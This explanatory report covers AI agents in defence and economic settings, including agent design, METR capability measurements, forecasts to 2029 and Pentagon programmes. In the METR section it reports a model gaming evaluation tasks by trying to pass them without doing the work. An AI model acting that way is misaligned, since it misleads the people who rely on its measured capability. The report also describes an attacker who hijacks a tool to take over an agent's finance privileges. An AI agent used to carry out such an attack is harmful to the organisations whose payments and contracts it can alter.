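# Autonomous AI agents in national security and economic competition: the gains and risks of early adoption

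## What is an AI agent, and what counts as adopting one early?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. Most agents today are built on a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and use tools to search databases, run code, send messages and place orders. Governments, armed forces and companies are adopting them fast, partly to save labour and partly because they believe the first to do so will gain an advantage that rivals cannot undo. That belief is hard to test while people mean different things by "agent", "first" and "advantage".

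Computer scientists have used the word "agent" since the 1970s without agreeing on a definition. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare two current ones. OpenAI's covers any system that independently accomplishes tasks for a user. Anthropic's requires that the language model direct its own process and choose its own tools. A booking program that follows a fixed script might meet OpenAI's definition but would not meet Anthropic's. Anthropic's better describes what is new. Automated planners have existed for decades, but their programmers had to anticipate each kind of situation, whereas a language model can read an unfamiliar document or error message and work out a next step.

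### How an agent works

Suppose a military supply officer has forty crates of helicopter parts on a ship, and the ship's destination port closes. A repair depot needs the parts within nine days.

If the officer puts the problem to a chatbot, it returns text: a list of nearby ports, a draft message to the shipping line, perhaps a warning about customs. The officer still has to check which ports are open, telephone the carriers and enter the new orders. An agent takes on most of that work, in a repeating cycle that Su, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, describe as a closed feedback loop. In the officer's case it might run like this:

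1. The officer states a goal and its limits: deliver the crates within nine days, spend no more than $60,000, keep any batteries off passenger aircraft.
2. The model drafts a plan. It will locate the ship, list the open ports, compare onward transport and book the best option.
3. The model calls a tool. It writes a short structured request, such as a query to the shipment database, and ordinary software around the model runs the query.
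4. That software feeds the result back to the model. The ship is two days out, and eleven of the crates hold lithium batteries.
5. The model revises the plan. The nearest open port does not handle batteries, so it drops that port and requests prices for a second.
6. The cycle repeats until the model judges the goal met, hits a limit that someone set in advance, or stops to ask the officer a question.

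Long tasks are fragile because rare errors compound over many actions, as Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues point out in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and nothing catches the failures, a 50-step task succeeds only about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). Real agents can do better than this, since an agent that reads its results may notice a failed booking and try again. They can also do worse, because a mistake such as misreading the cargo list at step 4 carries into every later step.

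A language model on its own retains nothing from one task to the next, so the surrounding software stores earlier inputs, actions and outcomes in a memory that the model can consult. After this episode, the memory might include the fact that the first port refuses batteries, which would save time at the next closure but cause trouble if the port later changed its rules.

Permissions determine what an agent can read or change. The supply agent needs to read shipping schedules but not to edit the payroll. Security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand describe a similar case in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews that access only once. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that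 the agent uses, inherits all of the agent's privileges, and changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. The agencies recommend least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires.

Several agents can also share a job in a multi-agent system. One agent might track the ship, a second price lorries and aircraft, and a third check the rules on dangerous goods, while a coordinating agent assembles the plan. Some agents create sub-agents to handle parts of a task. This arrangement is faster, and one agent can check another's work, but errors can also spread between agents. If the tracking agent reports the wrong arrival date and the others accept it, they will produce a plan that is consistent but based on the wrong date.

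### Autonomy and agency

*The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, a paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (Rickli and Knappe, 2026), distinguishes autonomy from agency, although people often use "autonomous" and "agentic" as synonyms. It defines autonomy as the power to act and decide independently, and agency as the degree to which a system can adapt to reach a goal in a complex environment with limited direct supervision. A stockroom program that orders ten filters whenever the count falls below five is autonomous, since nobody approves the order, but it has almost no agency.

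Agency in this sense comes in degrees, along four dimensions that Rickli and Knappe take over from the OpenAI white paper:

- *Complexity of the environment.* One tidy stock database is a simple environment. A dozen carriers, three customs authorities and a port whose status changes by the hour make a complex one.
- *Complexity of the goal.* "List the open ports" asks much less than "deliver in nine days, within budget, without breaking the rules on batteries".
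- *Independent execution.* This is how far the system gets, reliably, before a person has to step in.
- *Adaptability.* The test here is the unexpected event. When the second port closes too, does the system find another way, or does it keep submitting the same booking?

A system can score high on one dimension and low on another, so it is often unclear whether it counts as an agent. AlphaGo, for example, excelled at the hard goal of winning at the board game Go, but the rules of its environment never changed.

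Terminology still varies. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ties agency to the capacity to carry out intended actions, which depends partly on the available tools, and autonomy to how far designers intend the agent to operate without its user. A model that can call only a calculator therefore has low agency, however long it runs. An agent that has many powerful tools but asks the user before every step has high agency and low autonomy. Rickli and Knappe would hesitate to call that agent highly agentic, because independent execution is one of their four dimensions. Separating agency from autonomy is useful to an organisation deciding what to deploy, because a manager can change an agent's tools without changing how independently it operates, and vice versa.

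### Where a person approves

An agent's capabilities are distinct from its permissions, as the title of *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) suggests. Two terms describe the main ways of keeping a person involved. With a *human in the loop*, the agent proposes an action and waits for approval. For example, it finds an aircraft, and the officer approves the charter before the agent books it. With a *human on the loop*, the agent acts without waiting for approval, while the officer watches and can intervene.

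As users gain experience with an agent, they may stop approving each of its actions and instead step in only when needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks its user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched off all approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that they were still watching. That is plausible for programming, where a user can usually undo a bad edit, but it applies poorly to freight, where an interruption comes too late once the aircraft has left.

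Shavit and colleagues warn that a person who must approve many decisions has to make each one quickly, and approval can turn into a "rubber stamp". An officer who has approved thirty harmless database queries may well approve the thirty-first request, which charters the aircraft. The allied security agencies therefore advise organisations to require approval where an error would do serious damage or be hard to reverse, and they insist that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions those are. The supply agent could then read schedules and provisionally hold cargo space without asking, since a hold lapses by itself, but the officer would have to approve the charter and the payment.

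An agent can also stop on its own. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code paused most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops), and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic used Claude to classify these cases. The company acknowledges that the agent may not stop at the right moments, so these pauses supplement a fixed approval point but do not replace it.

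### Advisory tools, software agents and weapons

A decision-support tool gives advice but does not act on it. After the port closes, it might use live data to rank three routes by cost and arrival date, leaving the officer to choose one and issue the orders. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) makes the same distinction in a separate notice, where people set the goals, constraints and permissions, and an agent then carries out actions over time instead of only giving advice. In practice the distinction can blur, because an officer who always accepts the top-ranked route within seconds is in effect letting the tool decide.

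Autonomous weapons are a separate category from AI agents, although public debate often conflates the two. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone switches it on. The definition also covers weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The Congressional Research Service explains that the US categories depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A weapon that follows simple fixed rules can therefore qualify, even without a language model. The supply agent is not an autonomous weapon, however capable it becomes, because it does not select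 targets.

Weapons and other AI agents fall under different rules. Horowitz (2025), who oversaw the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the US has no requirement for a human in the loop, though officials and commentators often cite one. The Department of Defense instead requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard doesn't apply to an agent that books freight, so an army that wants a person to approve the charter has to write that rule itself. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the 2023 revision, lists even cyber weapons among the systems exempt from the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons.

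The term "agentic warfare" adds to the confusion. Its advocates use it to mean military planning and command in which networks of agents do much of the staff work, but Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says people routinely conflate it with autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

### Stages of adoption and sizes of advantage

An organisation can "adopt" agents in at least three senses, and they lie far apart.

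The first stage is *access*, when the supply office has a licence and the officer can choose whether to use the agent. The second is *regular use*. The officer gives the agent every rerouting job, but the office keeps its old posts, forms and chain of signatures, so a plan that takes the agent ten minutes still waits until the next day for a colonel's signature. The third is *reorganisation*, when the command rebuilds the work around the agent. It grants standing authority below a cost limit, merges stock databases that never matched, moves planners from routine bookings to the cases the agent cannot handle, and rehearses what to do when the agent fails. These changes are slow and expensive, and buying the software provides few of them.

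Most figures about adoption measure only the first stage, access to agents, and some don't measure even that. Rickli and Knappe describe "agent washing", the relabelling of ordinary chatbots as agents, and cite a 2025 report that found only about 130 genuine suppliers among the thousands of firms that claimed to sell agents. They also report that the consulting firm McKinsey has deployed more than 12,000 agents and often puts fewer consultants on each project. The number of agents shows access at most, and Rickli and Knappe doubt how agentic such systems are. The smaller project teams are better evidence because they suggest that the firm has changed how it works. Organisations also adopt agents at different speeds in different kinds of work. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's early 2026 sample of outside customers' traffic, and no other field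 came close, so an army could have rebuilt its programming teams around agents while its supply offices had hardly begun.

Advantages also differ in size and in how long they last. A *temporary lead* lasts until rivals copy it. If the officer's command reroutes parts in an hour while an opposing army takes two days, its lead is temporary if that army can buy a comparable agent next spring, though it may still matter a great deal in a war this winter. A *durable lead* lasts for years even though rivals can see it and are trying to close it, because it rests on something they cannot buy quickly, such as clean records or staff who have learned when to distrust the agent. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. Better logistics could contribute to such an advantage but seems unlikely to produce one alone.

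The stage of adoption does not determine the size of the advantage. An army can be the first to have access to agents and gain nothing, and a later adopter that reorganises well may overtake it. People who make claims about "early adoption" tend to overlook this, often by describing one stage and promising the reward of another. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (Friar and Payne, 2025), a short literature search for the Pentagon, quotes a clear example from Scale AI, which sells agents to the US military. When it announced a contract for a prototype, the company wrote that whichever country first makes AI a full part of how its military decides "will shape the history of the 21st century". Making AI a full part of military decisions is the third stage of adoption, and shaping a century implies at least a durable lead.

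## How capable are agents now, and what might they do by 2029?

An organisation that rebuilds its work around agents may take years to finish, so it is betting on what agents will be able to do by then. Most such bets rest on the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a non-profit research group, introduced this measure in March 2025. In its latest tests, the best agents succeed about half the time at tasks that would take a person a working week. They are much less dependable on the everyday work of the companies that build them, and forecasts for 2029 depend heavily on which finding the forecaster starts from.

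### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR gives the same tasks to people and to models. In its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the tasks ranged from one second of work to 16 hours. All of them involved software engineering or research, which METR acknowledged as an important limitation in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The procedure, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, runs as follows:

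1. People with relevant expertise attempt the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
2. Each model attempts each task about eight times, using software that lets it run code and call tools.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon, which is always shorter, is where it crosses 80%.

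One way to write the curve is P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k). Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and found a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026). If h is 16, those two points give k = 1. On that curve, the model would complete a one-hour task about 94% of the time and a 64-hour task 20% of the time. It would reach 99%, which might still be too low for payroll work, only on tasks of under ten minutes.

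The hours in a 50% horizon refer to human work. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that they do not measure how long the agent runs. An agent may need far less time than a person for the same task.

The first five values below come from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last comes from METR's November 2026 update, which *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays from the news site The Information.

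| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (evaluated) | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The doubling time has since fallen to about four months, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update. The speed-up surprised even forecasters who expected fast progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working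 week is close to the top of her range.

### Why long tasks are hard

Because errors compound, an agent that is 99% reliable at each step and never recovers from a failure completes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.366). Its 50% horizon, the length of task it can finish half the time, is about 69 steps. Halving the failure rate per step, from 1% to 0.5%, doubles that horizon to about 138 steps, even though a user would hardly notice the improvement on any single step.

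Recovery from errors has the same effect. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten failures, its failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. The original METR paper attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

This arithmetic does not account for how easily a failure can be repaired, which usually varies at work. The supply agent, for example, can resend a faulty query but may be unable to cancel a charter.

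### Where the measurements break down

METR called estimates above 16 hours unreliable on the test suite it used to evaluate Mythos. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually passes and others that it usually fails, but the best models had begun to pass the hardest tasks available. In the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 31 of 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and Cotra adds that METR more often had to guess the human times for these long tasks. As a result, the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours. Mythos looks better than its predecessors, but nobody can say by how much. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that METR gave the same caution about Mythos.

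Two reanalyses suggest that the trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. The post did not test the effect of METR using more skilled people on the harder tasks, a bias that could also change the doubling time.

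The second reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for a model, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If Fithian is right, METR's chart overstates the progress from GPT-4 to o1, and the progress since then is harder to dismiss.

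Cheating caused a different problem when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model often tried to pass tasks without doing them as intended. METR's normal rule counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of these figures robust.

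An employer would face the same difficulty as METR. An agent that passes a check without doing the work can look twenty times as capable as it is, and the employer will not know unless someone inspects the work itself.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tried to extend the range in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The working-week figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from this work. Because the human times for the new long tasks are estimates, the figure is better read as "days, not months" than as exactly 40 hours.

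### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks lack some of the difficulties of most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists four differences that METR acknowledges: a computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom tight, and few tasks penalize mistakes. Rerouting helicopter parts differs from METR's tasks in all four ways: no program can score the result until the crates arrive, carriers compete for the same aircraft, the budget is fixed, and a bad booking costs money. Witkin also objects that METR's estimates of how long the tasks take humans come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers.

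In May 2025, Gary Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* praised the care that went into the tasks but rejected human time as a measure of how hard a problem is for a machine. Marcus also dismissed a prediction then circulating that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks that take more than an hour.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) allows a rough check, using data on research tasks that OpenAI staff gave to coding agents. In March 2026, the agents completed an estimated 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so Marcus's doubts were justified, at least on those tasks at that time. By October, the figure was 46%. Over the same period, the completion rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

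The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had done on the shorter ones in March. Taken at face value, their horizon on real research work more than doubled in seven months. But OpenAI cautions, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the data, that staff may also have changed which tasks they delegated as the models improved. The true gain is larger if staff delegated harder tasks, and smaller if they learned to delegate the ones that agents do well.

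Naam reads the same data far less favourably because he requires 80% success. By his calculation, agents reach that level only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He finds that extrapolations from METR's tests overstate OpenAI's real 80% horizon 33-fold, and that this horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

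Definitions explain part of this gap. METR's task lengths are based on how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Dividing those lengths by ten would still leave a threefold gap. The rest probably reflects the messiness of real work. OpenAI's breakdown supports that explanation, since success depended heavily on the kind of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Task length alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can do a job.

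Agents' clearest weakness is work that calls for judgement. Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than the models at choosing which ideas to pursue, although one doubted this would last long.

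METR also tested open-ended work by comparing the cost of using people and agents to speed up the training of a small language model, a project that volunteers had already optimised heavily. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that agents were better value than people only on budgets below $3,300 at most, and that some models were not better value on any budget. METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

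The newest models do well but not consistently on office work with checkable answers. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives the company's own results. One benchmark consists of analysts' questions, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport, which the model must work out from expenditure reports. The model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. It got the rest wrong at least once, and an official who asked only once would have no easy way to tell which answers to doubt.

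### Extrapolating to March 2029

If the trend continued, the horizon in March 2029, 36 months after METR evaluated Mythos, would be 16 × 2^(36/d) hours, where d is the doubling time in months. Doubling every four months would mean nine doublings and a horizon of about 8,200 hours, or four years of one person's work. Doubling every seven months would give about 565 hours, or 14 working weeks.

These figures are an illustration, not a forecast, and they describe tasks at which the agent would fail half the time. The starting point matters as much as the pace:

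| Starting point | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tests, 50% success: 16 hours in March 2026 | 565 hours | 8,200 hours |
| METR's tests, 80% success: 4 hours in March 2026 | 140 hours | 2,050 hours |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 80% success, on Naam's reading: 16 minutes in October 2026 | 5 hours | 41 hours |

The top right and bottom left cells differ by a factor of more than 1,600, although both use doubling times that METR has reported. Naam sees slower growth, so he would think even the bottom row too generous. If the 16-minute figure doubled only once a year, it would reach about an hour and a half.

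Several things could break the trend. In the simple model of compounding errors, nine doublings require the rate of uncorrected errors to fall 512-fold. Developers have achieved large reductions so far partly through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post written after METR's January update, forecasts slower growth from 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer expand as quickly. The November update shows no slowdown yet.

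Gains may also stay concentrated in programming and mathematics, where Epoch AI found that AI progress had mainly accelerated. In those fields, a computer can check the answer and reward the model for getting it right, whereas a minister's briefing has no single correct answer to check against. No one could confirm an 8,200-hour horizon by METR's method either, because timing even two people on a task that long would take eight person-years.

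Progress could also outpace the trend. Agents that speed up AI research might shorten the doubling time further. Better error recovery might also let agents work indefinitely on some kinds of task, and measuring their time horizon in hours would then no longer be very useful.

### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, is the best-known source of forecasts of fast progress. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* used a scale like METR's for software tasks. As Naam summarises it, agents would be handling tasks of several months by late 2026 and of more than a year by the end of 2027. The working week that METR has measured is well short of several months. In an April 2026 update, the group's Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace, task length would grow from 16 hours in March 2026 to between 4,100 and 8,200 hours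 by March 2029.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters"), reports much later dates for a much more demanding event. It defines artificial general intelligence as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

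These forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest. Agents could complete software projects that would take a person four years by 2029 and still be worse at diplomacy than the best human diplomats in 2045. The forecasters disagree mainly about how far skill at checkable work carries over to other work. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* uses the trend to support a median forecast of about three years to general intelligence, even though it predicts that the pace will slow. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, an essay on METR's original study, rejects that kind of inference and argues that the study is evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

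Naam makes the strongest case among the sceptics because he relies on records of actual use and accepts that capabilities are growing. However, his evidence comes from AI research at two companies, and OpenAI's success rates roughly doubled in seven months. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was unsurprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and says a fuller understanding needs much more work.

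### What work each forecast implies

If progress follows the AI Futures Project's pace, agents in 2029 could attempt projects that now take one specialist years. A tax authority might ask an agent to replace an ageing payments system, or a logistics command might ask one to merge all its stock databases and write the software that runs on them. Officials would set the requirements and decide whether to accept the result. That decision would take a lot of work at a 50% success rate, because half of the systems would be faulty and some faults would be hard to find.

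The seven-month trend suggests that agents could complete assignments of a few months by 2029. These could include auditing one department's spending, moving a benefits office's records to new software, or writing the first full draft of a technical regulation with its cost estimates. Managers would commission this work much as they now hire consultants, and would need staff who know the subject well enough to reject a bad report.

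If Naam's 16 minutes are the better starting point, agents would handle tasks lasting from an hour or two to about a week, and would do four in five properly. They could check a claim against the rules, reconcile a month of invoices, summarise overnight reporting or reroute the forty crates. People would still divide up larger jobs, pass the pieces between offices and catch the one in five that went wrong.

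The Forecasting Research Institute's dates imply that, for two decades or so, the best people will keep an edge in at least some non-physical occupations. The survey question does not identify these occupations, but METR's results on judgement suggest they involve work such as deciding which programme to fund, weighing intelligence sources that contradict each other, or negotiating with an ally. Agents could still take over a great deal of routine work in the meantime. Rickli and Knappe cite a projection that agents will make 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, up from none in 2024. Even agents on Naam's slow path might reach that share if the decisions were small enough, such as which form a claimant needs or when to reorder filters.

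## What are armed forces using agents for?

Publicly documented military uses of agents are mostly routine, such as drafting reports, orders and other paperwork. Military plans go much further. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a memorandum dated 9 January 2026, orders the US armed forces to become "AI-first" and calls for agents to help with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.

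### The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy

The memorandum is the core of what the Pentagon calls its AI Acceleration Strategy. The Pentagon issued it alongside two related memoranda, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a speech on the programme three days later, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. The memorandum describes military AI as a race and directs the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend. The memorandum does not compare the two kinds of risk to support this claim.

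Seven "pace-setting projects" lead the strategy:

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Pair elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Develop agents for battle management and decision support |
| Ender's Foundry | Speed up AI-based simulation |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
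| Project Grant | Replace fixed deterrent postures with "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Give about three million staff access to commercial AI models |
| Enterprise Agents | Work out how to build and deploy office agents quickly and securely |

Each project has a single leader, who reports every month and had six months to demonstrate something to real users. The memorandum also says that continued funding for AI projects should depend largely on figures for usage and "mission impact". Usage is much easier to count than impact, so managers have a reason to raise the number of users whether or not the work improves.

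According to the memorandum, an AI-first force must not only use AI but also redesign its workflows as if AI had existed when they were first drawn up. This reorganisation is the most demanding stage of adoption, but most of the published figures measure access to AI.

### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is a secure website where Pentagon staff can use commercial models. It is approved for sensitive but unclassified information and opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. In *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office promised free training to every employee but set no target for how many should complete it. At the end of August 2026, the Pentagon added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok for work such as reconciling supply updates and drafting transport requirements, according to Executive Gov's *War Department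 Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*.

The number of GenAI.mil users has grown fast. An official counted 1.2 million in April, and by the end of August 1.7 million people had used the platform at least once. In late September, a senior official claimed that more than 2 million people had used it in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). If the last two figures are right, at least 300,000 people tried the platform for the first time within about a month, perhaps because ChatGPT had become available there, though the officials may have counted users differently.

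These figures are a poor measure of how much people use the platform. In early May, the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026) reported 1.3 million users and "tens of millions" of prompts since December. Even 100 million prompts would average only 77 per user in almost five months, or about one every two days. Presumably some staff used it constantly and many others tried it once or twice.

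The count of agents has a similar weakness. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, Jacob Glassman, a Pentagon research official, told a conference in April that staff had built 100,000 agents in two weeks. That total would count an agent that runs a supply office's daily reconciliation the same as one that somebody built in ten minutes and never opened again.

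Glassman attributed these numbers partly to pressure on staff. The department had lost experienced people through a resignation programme, the war with Iran had added work, and leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil. One short-staffed team told him that the report it wrote for Congress using GenAI.mil was its best in five years. But he doubted that the Pentagon would ever have "cold, hard metrics" for all the efficiency gains, any more than it had for the move from typewriters to word processors.

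### Who measured the savings

The Pentagon has figures for a few individual tasks. Its GenAI.mil Task Force sends technical staff to work inside units, including the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). The best-known result comes from the 101st Airborne Division. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the task force, said in November that his team had built an agent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, that cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported this claim and his description of a second agent, which writes incident reports for the White House's World Cup task force.

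An unnamed official gave the Washington Examiner a larger example involving operations orders for US forces in Latin America. Fortune (2026) reported another from Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the AI programme, involving the annual reports that Congress requires.

| Task | Before | With AI | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber workflow, 101st Airborne | 100 hours | 15 hours | Leader of the team that built the agent |
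| Incident report, World Cup task force | about 20 minutes | 90 seconds | Leader of the team that built the agent |
| Operations orders, XVIII Airborne Corps | 9 to 12 months | about 6 weeks | Unnamed Pentagon official |
| Report to Congress | 200 staff hours | 5 hours | Head of the Pentagon's AI programme |

The claimed savings are all 85% or more, and every figure comes from someone who built or promotes the tools. Michael's figure reads more like an illustration of what is possible than a measurement. The operations orders involved generative AI, which may have been a chatbot rather than an agent.

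Nobody has said whether the new times include checking. Suppose an officer needs five minutes to verify an incident report that took 90 seconds to produce. The job then takes six and a half minutes, and the saving falls from 92% to about 67%, which would still be very useful. But if the officer skips the check to keep the full saving, a wrong street name could send a response team to the wrong place. Checking would matter less to the cyber workflow, where ten hours of it would reduce the saving from 85% to 75%.

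The gains are plausible, because language models are good at drafting documents in a fixed format from supplied material. To measure the gains, the Pentagon would need to give the same task to similar teams with and without the agent, then compare their hours and errors.

### How Agent Network works

The Pentagon's Agent Network, announced on 25 June 2026, applies agents to combat decisions. Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, are among the main contractors. The Pentagon has published only an outline, so the steps below are an invented example of what might happen when an enemy radar switches on.

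1. *Scanning.* Agents continuously search intelligence feeds and the military's own operational systems. One notices the radar signal and matches it to a vehicle in a satellite image.
2. *Translating.* The agents turn what they find into a structured set of options. They check which aircraft are in range and what stands near the vehicle, then draft three choices: strike it, jam it or keep watching.
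3. *Presenting.* The options reach the commander "within seconds".
4. *Deciding.* The commander picks an option, asks for more information or rejects them all.

According to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, the Pentagon's June announcement said that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". By that description, a person is in the loop and the system is not an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. The January memorandum was less restrictive. It asked for agents to support battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The two texts are compatible if the agents only prepare material at each step, but the June announcement does not rule out later versions that do more.

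The commander's choice also depends on decisions by the agents that nobody approves. In the example, the agents decided that the radar deserved attention and that three options were worth showing. If they mistook a civilian weather radar for a military one, the commander would see a list of responses to a threat that didn't exist. The commander would have little chance to notice the mistake, because only seconds are set aside for the display and no time is added for verification.

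*Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Agent Network "will undergo" testing and operational evaluation. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, nonetheless called it "warfighting AI at operational scale" on launch day. It is safer to treat Agent Network as a project that has begun than as a system commanders already rely on.

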